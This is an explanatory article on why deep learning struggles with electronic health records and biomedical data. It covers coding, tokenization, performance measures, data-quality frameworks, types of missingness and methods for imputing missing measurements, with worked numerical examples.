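# How data quality, volume and heterogeneity cause deep learning to fail on health records and biomedical data

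## Health records, biomedical data and the models trained on them

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a network of many layers learns to turn raw inputs, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the test results in a patient's file, into a prediction. Medical researchers train these networks to find disease in scans, to predict which patients are about to deteriorate or will return to hospital within a month, and to sort tumours by gene activity. Much of the data comes from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files that hospitals and clinics keep of each patient's care. The rest is other biomedical data: images from scanners and microscopes, DNA sequences, and laboratory measurements of genes and proteins.

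Hospitals keep records mainly to treat patients and bill for treatment, rather than to train models. The records contain missing values and entry errors. Hospitals, clinics and laboratories measure and code the same disease differently, and some diseases have few patients anywhere. A neural network learns the patterns in its training data, including those caused by these faults, so it can perform well on its developers' data but poorly at another hospital.

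### What a health record contains

A textbook chapter, *Electronic Health Records as Source of Research Data* (2023), lists demographics, vital signs, diagnoses, treatment plans, drugs, allergies, immunizations, test results and radiology reports among the contents of a record. Some of this is free text. The radiology images are usually stored in a separate archive.

Much of the rest consists of codes. Clinicians describe the same condition in many ways, and a code gives software one identifier to search for and count. Diagnoses have codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The first character of an ICD code marks a chapter of the manual, and each further character narrows the meaning. In J18.9, J stands for the respiratory system, J18 for pneumonia without an identified organism, and the final 9 for no further detail. Laboratory tests have LOINC codes (Logical Observation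 Identifiers Names and Codes), and drugs have ATC codes (Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical), such as B01AC06 for low-dose aspirin. American hospitals use CPT codes for procedures.

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how these entries are made at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. After a stay, trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnosis codes for billing. The order of the codes only roughly reflects their importance, since the billing department has little reason to rank them well. One table holds the drugs that doctors prescribed, and another holds the doses that nurses gave. Nurses log each dose by scanning a barcode on the patient's wristband, but the hospital introduced the scanners only between 2014 and 2016, so earlier doses are missing from that table. Each bedside measurement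 has two times, one for when the value applied and one for when staff validated it.

A record is therefore an indirect measure of the patient's state, because it holds what staff observed, ordered and billed. A lactate result exists because a doctor suspected a problem and ordered the test, and a pneumonia code reflects how a coder interpreted the doctor's notes.

Four collections of records recur in research on this subject. MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, covers about 365,000 people and 94,458 intensive care stays in its current release, according to *M3*, a paper on querying it through language models. The eICU database, introduced in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), holds over 200,000 intensive care admissions from across the United States. HiRID, from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, has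 fewer admissions (almost 34,000) but an entry every two minutes. Epic Cosmos pools de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from health systems that use software from the American company Epic, and only contributing health systems have access to it.

### From a hospital stay to a model's input

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a health record has to be converted first. The table shows the raw entries for an invented patient, a 67-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia, and one way of turning them into tokens. A token is one discrete symbol in the sequence that a model receives.

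| Time | Raw entry | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Emergency admission, woman aged 67 | start marker; age 65–69; female; emergency admission |
| 14:10 | Heart rate 112, temperature 38.9 °C | heart rate, 9th decile; temperature, 10th decile |
| 14:20 | Doctor orders blood lactate | lactate ordered |
| 14:30 | Nurse draws the blood | none |
| 15:15 | Laboratory reports lactate of 3.8 mmol/L (LOINC 2524-7) | lactate result, 9th decile |
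| 15:40 | Nurse gives the antibiotic ceftriaxone (ATC J01DD04) | ceftriaxone given |
| 16:10 | Heart rate 98 | heart rate, 7th decile |
| Day 4 | Discharge | discharged home |
| Day 9 | Coder assigns J18.9 | pneumonia, J18.9; end marker |

The older kind of input is a grid with one row per hour and one column per measurement. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2017) set a common standard for such time series, with over 40,000 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and labels for four prediction tasks. (A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.) The first three hours of the invented stay come out like this:

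| Hour | Heart rate | Temperature | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00–15:00 | 112 | 38.9 | empty |
| 15:00–16:00 | empty | empty | 3.8 |
| 16:00–17:00 | 98 | empty | empty |

Five of the nine cells are empty, and the network needs a number in each. Engineers often fill a gap with the last known value, and may add a second grid of ones and zeros to mark which cells held a real measurement. The gaps can also carry information (informative missingness), because staff tend to measure sicker patients more often.

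The token sequence has no empty cells, because an event that nobody recorded produces no token. It does require other decisions, beginning with what time to assign each event. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), a laboratory test produces one entry when the doctor orders it and another when the result arrives, which prevents a model from using the result before it was available. If an engineer had stamped the woman's lactate value with the time of the blood draw, a model making a prediction at 14:45 would have had a number that no doctor would see for another half hour.

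Numbers also have to be converted to symbols. The usual method divides all training values of one test into ten groups of equal size and keeps only the group number. *Representation Before Training* (2026) notes that potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 mEq/L, which differ in their danger to the heart, will probably fall into the same group, and no later stage of training can recover the difference. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model that Epic trained on Cosmos, describes using 30 groups instead, with those at the extremes holding as little as 0.1% of the values. The model's vocabulary still has no token for any procedure with fewer than 10,000 instances in the whole dataset, so those procedures never appear in its input.

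Practice differs on whether to represent an event as one token or several, and on whether to mark the passage of time. *Curiosity-0826-4B* splits aspirin's ATC code into three tokens. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two ways of representing events and notes that splitting them gives a smaller vocabulary but longer sequences. The same paper tried marking time with extra tokens for 13 interval lengths, from five minutes to over six months. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) omits such tokens because they do not seem to help, and *Representation Before Training* found slightly better average scores without them.

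### How a network learns from each input

A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node in the first layer receives one piece of the input, such as a grid cell, the brightness of a pixel or the activity of a gene. Each node in a later layer takes a weighted combination of the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces the prediction. A network with no layers in between and a suitable output function is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes (Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2018, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*). The layers in between let the network build its own intermediate features. Training means finding good values for the weights, which are the network's parameters.

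For the grid, training is usually supervised: every stay comes with a label, say 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 if not. The network outputs a probability p, and a formula called the loss scores it against the label y:

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

If the patient died, the loss is 0.22 when the network gave a probability of death of 0.8, and 1.61 when it gave 0.2. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many patients. The y in the formula is the recorded label, so if a coder entered the wrong outcome, training pushes the network towards that error.

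Networks for token sequences are usually trained to predict each token from all those before it. The loss at each step is −ln of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. That token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the records by hand. A record foundation model is a large model trained this way on many patients' records and then applied to many different prediction tasks. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of them called Comet on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients in Cosmos. Comet takes a patient's history and generates multiple possible continuations, one token at a time. If 5 of 25 continuations contain a hospital admission within a year, the estimated risk is 20%.

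Such a model learns to continue the record. The next token may reflect a change in the patient's body, but it may equally reflect ward routine, such as a blood test scheduled for six in the morning.

### Measures of performance

Studies of these models repeatedly use four measures, and one invented example illustrates them all. A model estimates the risk of death for 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 100 die. The example uses only three different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

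| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Suppose the hospital raises an alert at a predicted risk of 20% or more. This produces 200 alerts, and 60 of those patients die. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Raising the threshold to 80% lowers sensitivity to 30% and increases positive predictive value to 60%.

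**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The patient who died scores higher in 49,200 pairs and ties in 34,600, so the AUROC is (49,200 + 34,600 / 2) / 90,000, or about 0.74.

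**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. The two match exactly in the first two rows of the table. In the third, the model predicts 80% but 60% die, so it overestimates the risk for the patients with the highest predicted risk. Researchers usually show calibration as a plot. Waxler and colleagues, for example, sort patients into equal groups by predicted probability and plot each group's average prediction against the fraction that had the outcome. A well-calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal.

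One of these measures can change while another stays the same. Halving every predicted risk would spoil the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.74, because the ranking of patients would not change. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. In a hospital where only 10 of 1,000 patients die, a model with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among survivors would raise about 160 alerts, 6 of them correct. Its positive predictive value would be under 4%, with the AUROC unchanged.

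### Dimensions of data quality

Researchers in medical informatics, the study of health data and the systems that hold them, worried about the quality of records long before deep learning. One of them, Johan van der Lei, proposed as a first law that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. The most common framework for describing the faults comes from a 2013 review by Nicole Weiskopf and Chunhua Weng, which Weiskopf (2015) reprinted in *Enabling the Reuse of Electronic Health Record Data through Data Quality Assessment*. They reviewed 95 articles, found 27 terms for aspects of quality, often with overlapping meanings, and reduced them to five dimensions.

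*Completeness* is whether the record contains a given truth about the patient. If the woman with pneumonia also has diabetes and nobody entered it, her record is incomplete. *Correctness* is whether what the record contains is true. Of the measures in the previous example, completeness is like sensitivity (the share of true facts that are recorded) and correctness is like positive predictive value (the share of recorded facts that are true). *Concordance* is agreement between entries, or between the record and another source. A note that mentions diabetes and a code list that omits it are not concordant. *Plausibility* is whether a value makes sense given general medical knowledge, which a heart rate of 1,120 does not. *Currency* is whether an entry represents the patient at the time of interest. A body weight from three years ago may have been correct when it was recorded but be out of date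 now.

Of the 95 articles, 61 assessed completeness, 57 correctness, 16 concordance, 7 plausibility and 4 currency. Correctness takes the most work to assess because it requires a reference standard, such as a patient interview or a second set of records. Plausibility checks take less work but catch fewer errors. For example, a range check will not catch a nurse's entry of 121 for a heart rate of 112.

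Kahn and colleagues later merged the competing vocabularies into *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (2016). Its three categories are completeness, plausibility and conformance (whether data comply with the expected format and definitions). It also separates verification, a check against the organization's own data, from validation, a check against an accepted outside standard. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* (Penev, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 later studies. Of these, 21 looked at completeness and 14 at correctness or accuracy, so the older terms remain in use beside the newer ones.

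The correctness and completeness of real records vary so widely that no single figure is useful. Weiskopf and Weng cite a 1997 review that found correctness between 44% and 100% and completeness between 1.1% and 100%, depending on the clinical concept. Even for one concept, blood pressure, a 2010 review found completeness between 0.1% and 51%. Weiskopf and Weng conclude that it is generally unwise to assume anything about one dataset from another. Quality also depends on the task. A record with one blood pressure reading a year may be enough to study long-term hypertension but is useless for a model that expects hourly values.

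### The 2017 review by Miotto and colleagues

The five dimensions leave out the number of patients. Miotto, Wang and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on images, health records, genomics and wearable sensors in *Deep learning for healthcare* (2017), one of the first reviews of deep learning in medicine. They listed data volume and data quality as separate obstacles, along with three others: diseases change over time while many models took a single static input, the causes of most diseases are only partly known, and clinicians need to understand why a model makes a prediction.

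On volume they offered a rule of thumb, with the caveat that no hard guidelines exist: a network needs at least about ten times as many training samples as it has parameters. For a sense of scale, take a grid of 48 hours by 20 measurements, feeding one layer of 100 nodes and a single output. That small network has about 96,000 parameters, so the rule calls for some 960,000 patients, roughly ten times the number of intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. (Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its computation, are a later approach to the same question.)

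Miotto and colleagues added that the supply of patients is finite. Developers of image or speech recognition can collect more examples, but medicine had about 7.5 billion people to draw on in 2016, many of whom had no access to primary care and so could contribute little data. The researchers also argued in their review that diseases are harder to tell apart than objects in photographs, so a robust model needs more data.

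The review describes health data as heterogeneous, ambiguous, noisy and incomplete. Its example is type 2 diabetes, which can appear in a record as a haemoglobin A1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) above 7.0, as the ICD-9 code 250.00, or as words in a clinical note. A patient's record may contain only one of these, so a project that selects patients by code will select different people from one that selects them by test result.

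The two obstacles interact, because pooling records from ten hospitals to get more patients also brings in ten sets of testing and coding habits. To work around the shortage, Miotto and colleagues proposed gathering more kinds of data on each patient, building expert knowledge into the models, learning from unlabelled records, and training across institutions without moving sensitive patient data. Ching and colleagues, who reviewed deep learning across biology and medicine a year later, likewise found that a lack of labelled data and the legal and privacy restrictions on health records were limiting the methods.

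## Missing measurements

In a table with one column for every test a hospital offers, most cells are empty, because each patient undergoes only a few of the hundreds of possible examinations. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) reports missing rates as high as 80% for many items. Some tests are recorded much less often than others. In the records of cancer patients at one German hospital, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) found a creatinine result for 86% of time steps, but a differential count, which breaks white blood cells down by type, for only about 12%.

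Statisticians call the filling of such gaps imputation. How much harm it does depends largely on why the values are missing.

### Why a value is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three cases. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, can illustrate all three. A healthy level is around 1 mg/dL, and a level of 2 or more suggests the kidneys are failing.

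A creatinine value is *missing completely at random* if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the patient. For example, an analyser breaks down and the laboratory loses that morning's samples. The patients who still have results are a random sample of all patients, so the loss shrinks the dataset without biasing it.

The value is *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on information that the record contains. Intensive care staff may measure creatinine every day and ward staff twice a week. If the record includes the unit, and gaps within each unit are unrelated to kidney function, an engineer can correct for the difference. (The name is confusing, because these gaps are not random in the everyday sense.)

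A value is *missing not at random* if the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. For example, a doctor may order a creatinine test because a patient looks swollen, but not record the swelling. Patients without a result then tend to have healthier kidneys than patients with one, and nothing else in the record explains the difference.

In Fan's notation, X is the complete table, including values nobody measured, X_obs is the recorded part, and M is a grid with a 1 for each recorded cell and a 0 for each empty one.

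Missing completely at random: P(M | X) = P(M)

Missing at random: P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs)

Missing not at random: P(M | X) also depends on the unrecorded part of X

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 have injured kidneys and a creatinine of 2.5, and the other 800 have a creatinine of 0.9, so the true average is 1.22. Doctors test 180 of the injured patients and 200 of the others, and the average result is 1.66. An engineer who fills every gap with 1.66 gives 600 people with healthy kidneys a value that suggests kidney disease. If the record shows which patients have the injury, the engineer can remove the error by filling each group's gaps with that group's average. Otherwise, the engineer can't detect the error from the recorded values.

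A test that nobody ordered usually belongs to the third case, because much of what makes a doctor suspicious enough to order one (the patient's colour, a worried relative, a hunch) never becomes a coded entry. Exceptions include blood tests that follow a fixed ward schedule and tests that another hospital did but never shared.

Researchers cannot determine from the data alone which case applies. Pan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Missing Covariates*, examined a study of 335 older adults in which 53.8% had no spinal fluid measurement, because the procedure is invasive and was optional. A statistical test gave evidence that the measurements were not missing completely at random, and sex was associated with whether a measurement was missing. The researchers still could not rule out that whether a measurement was missing also depended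 on its value.

### What an order reveals without its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information the ordering of a test carries, apart from its result. They studied 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked whether the records listed each patient as alive in July 2009. They included 272 laboratory tests, each ordered for at least 1,000 patients. For every patient and test, they drew one result at random from the year, which gave almost 8.9 million observations.

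Their first experiment used a regression model to predict survival from age, sex, race and whether the patient had a given test, without using the test's result. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having an order was associated with survival. Tested patients were more likely to die in 211 of these, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. Tested patients were more likely to survive in the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests that doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A missing measurement can therefore be associated with better or worse survival, depending on the test.

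The second experiment compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour of the day, the day of the week and, for patients with an earlier test of the same type, the time between the two. Agniel and colleagues could fit models with two consecutive tests for 210 types of test. For 174 of these, timing or result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of those 174 (68%). Much of this advantage came from the interval between tests, which was the best single predictor more often than any other variable. With only one test per patient, timing and result performed about equally well, and the result or its high-or-low flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 types of test.

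The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, illustrates the effect. Each row of the table compares patients with a normal count to patients with an abnormal one.

| Patients with a normal count | Alive after three years | Patients with an abnormal count | Alive, low count | Alive, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
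| Tested less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% | Tested at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 am had worse survival than patients with an abnormal result at 4 pm. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly ill, so the hour of a test reflects how ill staff judged the patient to be. Separating inpatients from other patients explained only part of the pattern.

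Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple regression models, each with one type of test. A model that also included diagnoses and drugs would already have some of the information that timing provides. Some test results also vary naturally over the day, so biology may account for part of the effect of the hour. But the finding held for a second outcome, readmission within 30 days, where timing was more predictive than the result for 56 of 70 tests. A deep network trained on timestamped records has access to all of this information, whether or not its developers intended to use it.

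### Simple filling and missing indicators

The crudest way to handle missing measurements is to drop every patient who lacks any. If 20 tests are each missing independently for 10% of patients, only 12% of patients have all 20, so developers nearly always fill in the missing values instead.

**Mean filling** replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded values. This preserves that average, but it makes patients look more alike than they are and distorts the relations between variables. In the invented hospital, 620 of 1,000 patients would share a creatinine of exactly 1.66. A flexible network might learn that this number usually means "not tested", but it could not tell untested patients from the few with a real result of 1.66.

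**Carrying the last value forward** fills a gap with the patient's most recent measurement. It suits measurements that change slowly, but it can't fill gaps before the first measurement. It can also make recovering patients look sicker than they are, because staff test patients less often as they recover, so the last value on file may come from the worst day of the stay.

A **missing indicator** is an extra input that marks whether a value is missing. The empty cell itself gets some fixed number. With m = 1 for a recorded value and m = 0 for a gap, a simple regression model computes

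score = a + b·x + c·(1 − m)

and converts the score to a probability. For untested patients x is always the same fixed number, so training can adjust c until their predicted risk matches how often the outcome occurred among them. The choice of fixed number stops mattering. The model has learned the risk of untested patients directly, without guessing what their results would have been.

**Multiple imputation** fills in each missing value several times. In the most common version, chained equations, the program starts with a rough guess in every gap. It then takes one variable, say creatinine, and fits a regression that predicts it from all the others, using the patients who have a result. It replaces the creatinine guesses with predictions plus random variation, does the same for each of the other variables, and repeats the cycle several times. Running the whole procedure more than once gives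 several completed datasets with different filled values. The analyst fits a model to each dataset and combines the models' outputs. The spread between the outputs reflects how uncertain the guesses are, which a single filled value would not show. The standard method assumes that values are missing at random.

Statisticians who study causes usually recommend using the outcome to help impute missing values, but in clinical prediction the outcome is not yet known. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, tried multiple imputation with and without the outcome and found no notable difference in their data. They point out that the outcome was hard to predict from the other variables, so it probably contained little information about them either.

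### GRU-D, a network with decay

The methods above fill the table first and train the model afterwards. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, built the filling into the network. Their model, GRU-D, is a recurrent network, which reads a time series step by step and carries a summary called the hidden state from each step to the next. (GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a standard design, and D for decay.)

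GRU-D keeps two extra numbers for each variable at each step t. The mask m_t is 1 if staff measured the variable at that step and 0 if they did not. The time gap δ_t is the time since the last measurement. If s_t is the clock time of step t, then

δ_t = 0 at the first step

δ_t = s_t − s_{t−1} if the variable has a value at the previous step

δ_t = s_t − s_{t−1} + δ_{t−1} if it does not

The decay γ_t turns the time gap into a number between 0 and 1, and the network uses it to mix the last value with the average x̄ over the training data:

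γ_t = exp(−max(0, w·δ_t + b))

filled value = m_t·x_t + (1 − m_t)·[γ_t·x_last + (1 − γ_t)·x̄]

Suppose a patient has a creatinine of 2.0 at midnight, and other blood results arrive at 04:00 and 10:00 without creatinine. The time gap is 4 hours at 04:00 and 6 + 4 = 10 hours at 10:00. With w = 0.1 per hour and b = 0, the decay at 10:00 is exp(−1), or about 0.37. If the average creatinine is 1.0, the filled value at 10:00 is 0.37 × 2.0 + 0.63 × 1.0, or about 1.37. The same calculation gives 1.67 at 04:00 and, if there is still no new creatinine test, 1.14 at 20:00.

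GRU-D learns a separate w and b for each variable during training, along with all its other weights. A second decay shrinks the hidden state in a similar way. The mask is also a direct input to the network, so GRU-D can distinguish a filled 1.37 from a measured one. In a model trained to predict deaths in intensive care, Che and colleagues found that most variables had nearly constant decay rates. A few, such as temperature, breathing rate and the acidity of arterial blood, decayed quickly, so the model relied less on old values for them.

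On two intensive care datasets, GRU-D outperformed the same type of network when that network's missing values were filled in with the mean or the last measurement. GRU-D is based on the idea that the body tends to return to normal, so its estimate of a missing value drifts from the last measurement towards the average across patients. That is reasonable for a fever, but wrong for a patient with chronic kidney disease whose creatinine has been 2.0 for years.

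### Learning without filling the gaps

A decade later, some researchers no longer fill the gaps. In *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*, Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from image recognition in which a network learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. Their model, AID-MAE, uses one mask to mark the cells that were originally empty and another to hide a random 25% of the recorded values during training.

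Take a patient with eight cells, five of them recorded. The training program hides one of the five, for example a creatinine of 2.0. The first half of the network, the encoder, receives only the four remaining values with their times and positions in the table. The second half, the decoder, receives the encoder's output, with the same placeholder in the other four positions, and predicts all eight values. The loss is

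loss = average squared error on the visible values + average squared error on the hidden values

The three cells that were empty from the start do not count, because their true values are unknown. To predict the hidden creatinine value well, the network has to learn how creatinine relates to the patient's other results. Developers then train the encoder further on a labelled task such as predicting death.

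Xiang and colleagues pretrained the model on 92,938 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV and tested it on the first 24 hours of each stay. They also used the PhysioNet Challenge 2012 data, a public set of about 12,000 intensive care stays. Their comparison included DuETT, an earlier network that replaces missing values with zeros and flags them as missing, and XGBoost, a widely used method that sums the predictions of many small decision trees and is hard to outperform on tabular data. The figures are AUROCs.

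| Model | Death, MIMIC-IV | Stay under 72 hours, MIMIC-IV | Death, PhysioNet | Kidney injury, PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.807 | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.748 |
| Same network without pretraining | 0.839 | 0.723 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| XGBoost | 0.867 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| DuETT | 0.864 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.767 |
| AID-MAE | 0.877 | 0.776 | 0.782 | 0.773 |

AID-MAE scored highest on every task, but it beat XGBoost by only 0.002 to 0.013. The gain from pretraining was larger, up to 0.053. The model did worse when the researchers pretrained it on PhysioNet data with missing values filled in by chained equations than when they pretrained it on the incomplete table.

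AID-MAE's encoder never receives empty cells, so the model can also run on a dataset that lacks some of the variables it was trained on. PhysioNet, for example, has no entries for vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. With the encoder from MIMIC-IV frozen and only a simple final layer trained on PhysioNet, AID-MAE scored 0.731 for predicting death, compared with 0.709 for DuETT.

Even with the empty cells left out, the input shows which tests staff performed, because the encoder receives a position for every value. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles informative missingness only implicitly. The same holds for the token sequences used by record foundation models.

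### Recovering values from the rest of the chart

Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the record. A patient with no haemoglobin A1c result may have a diagnosis of diabetes, which suggests the result would have been high. Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, tested whether a language model could help automate this reasoning.

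Researchers studied 1,000 adults in primary care at a hospital in North Carolina. They wanted ten measurements per patient, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), each classed as healthy or unhealthy. The typical record held six. In earlier work, clinicians had listed 20 search terms that linked missing measurements to diagnoses, and trained reviewers had spent 100 hours applying the list by hand to the charts of 100 patients.

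The new program searched the descriptions of each patient's diagnosis codes for terms on a list. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, to write longer lists, first from the names of the measurements alone and then with the clinicians' terms as examples. Two clinicians reviewed the 275 codes that the second list matched, and the researchers kept the 243 that at least one clinician approved. The 100 reviewed patients had 413 missing items.

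| Method | Items recovered, of 413 |
|---|---|
| Reviewers reading the charts | 45 |
| Program with the clinicians' 20 terms | 51 |
| Program with the language model's list, no examples | 3 |
| Program with the language model's list, given examples | 55 |
| The same list after clinicians' review | 45 |

The final list matched the reviewers' total, but the counts for individual measurements differed. The program recovered 28 values of C-reactive protein, while the reviewers recovered 10. The reviewers found more values for homocysteine (an amino acid in the blood) and kidney function, probably because they could see documents outside the coded data. The clinicians' 20 terms had recovered slightly more than the final list, partly through doubtful matches, such as treating a urinary tract infection as evidence of high C-reactive protein. The language model therefore added little to the count.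 Most of the gain in scale came from automation, which let the researchers process all 1,000 patients and recover 531 of 4,009 missing items (13%).

The method is biased because it can only mark a missing item as unhealthy. A diabetes code implies a high haemoglobin A1c, but the lack of a code doesn't show that the value is normal, so healthy patients' missing values stay missing. Across the 1,000 patients, the median share of unhealthy measurements rose from 0.33 to 0.375. A network trained on such data could learn that anyone with a value recovered this way is ill.

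### Recent comparisons of the methods

Gao and colleagues compared the main methods of filling in missing values when predicting bloodstream infections. They used 30,862 episodes from 2012 and 2013 in which a patient at University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, had a catheter in a large vein. In 970 of them (3.1%), the patient developed a bloodstream infection. Each day, a regression model used 21 variables to estimate the risk of infection over the next seven days. They randomly split the admissions into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

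Missing indicators generally did best. Their mean AUROC peaked at 0.782, compared with 0.776 for filling gaps with the median or most common value and 0.768 for regression imputation, which fills each gap once with a regression's prediction. They also took the least time to impute. Adding indicators improved all the other methods, and the best combination reached 0.783. Calibration was more mixed, and on several days other methods came closer to the true number of infections.

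These gaps between methods are small. The study's design also favours indicators, because a random split puts the same wards, doctors and years in both the training and the test data, so an indicator means the same thing in both.

Pan and colleagues tested eight methods on simulated data, where they knew the true answer. Each dataset had 300 people, and a regression estimated how a spinal fluid marker of Alzheimer's disease relates to a cognitive score, adjusting for age and sex. The researchers deleted 25%, 50% or 75% of the marker values under each of Rubin's three cases and repeated every set-up 500 times. In another experiment with more skewed data, they made the gaps depend on both the unseen marker values and the cognitive score. The table gives the error in the marker's estimated effect as a percentage of the true effect.

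| Method | Completely random gaps, 75% missing | Gaps depend on the marker, 75% missing | Gaps depend on the marker and the score, 58% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping incomplete patients | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| Multiple imputation | 8% | 6% | 47% |
| Nearest neighbours | 46% | 51% | 67% |
| Support vector machine | 114% | 124% | 81% |
| Random forest | 61% | 60% | 39% |
| Simple neural network | 5% | 2% | 11% |
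| Generative adversarial network | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| Variational autoencoder | 3% | 0.1% | 8% |

The variational autoencoder did best overall. This network compresses each patient's data into a few numbers with a known probability distribution, then reconstructs the data from those numbers to fill the gaps. Multiple imputation did reasonably well except when the gaps also depended on the outcome. Its error then rose to 47% with 300 people and was still 29% with 2,000.

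Dropping patients with missing values worked well when missingness depended only on the marker. The relation between marker and score is the same among the remaining patients, so regression can still estimate it, though less precisely. When the score also affects who has missing values, the remaining patients' scores are no longer typical for their marker level.

Test ordering in hospitals probably resembles the last column most, since doctors test the patients they fear will do badly. The simulated data were easier to handle than hospital data in one respect, because every person had at least a 5% chance of having the marker recorded, whereas doctors may never order some tests for whole groups of patients. Pan and colleagues also measured the accuracy of a regression estimate rather than of predictions for individuals, and they did not include missing indicators. Their results therefore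 do not contradict those from Leuven, since a method can distort a marker's estimated effect and still rank patients well. The four methods they applied to the real data on 335 older adults gave similar estimates.

The German cancer study examines whether a model predicts disease or only detects signs that doctors are already looking for it. Lübberstedt and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 2.78 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The model predicted which of 162 diagnoses would newly appear in a patient's record within two years. Only 43.1% of the entries held a real measurement, even after the researchers excluded patients with very sparse data. A separate transformer filled in the rest.

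Tests shortly before a diagnosis may belong to the investigation that leads to it. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation without diagnoses recorded in the first 90 days after the laboratory data ended. The AUROC for death hardly changed, at 0.696 against 0.697. The AUROC fell most for bacterial infections, by 0.062, and for type 2 diabetes it fell to 0.589, not far above chance. So investigations already under way account for some of the performance but not most of it. The check cannot exclude slower effects of the same kind, since doctors may test a frail patient more often for years. Filling in missing values does not remove information about testing frequency, because the transformer receives one token for each day with at least one test, and the number of tokens reflects how often staff drew blood.

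### Signal or trap

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use the pattern of missing values. Agniel and colleagues argue that it should, because they see the effects of hospital routines as information rather than noise or a fault in the data. A test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which are usually not coded anywhere else, so a model that ignores the timing loses that information. The gains in Leuven from indicators that mark missing values support their argument.

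The opposing worry is that such a model learns how staff order tests, which can change. Suppose doctors at a hospital order lactate for 200 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 200 die, as do 16 of the 800 without the test. A model whose only input is whether a patient had the test predicts a 15% risk for tested patients and 2% for the others, and its AUROC is 0.74. Then the hospital adds lactate to the standard admission panel, with no change in its patients. Every patient now has the test, so the model predicts a 15% risk for all 1,000, or 150 deaths, when 46 will die. Its AUROC drops to 0.5.

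Gao and colleagues raise this objection to their own best method. If a hospital required nurses to tick a box for every routine check, gaps that used to be informative would no longer be. They also give a real example. One of their 21 variables concerned ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, which Leuven's doctors rarely ordered after 2017. A model trained on the 2012–2013 records would lack that variable for nearly every later patient. Agniel and colleagues likewise caution that a model built on their data might be useful only at their two hospitals, and that such models need updating as practice changes.

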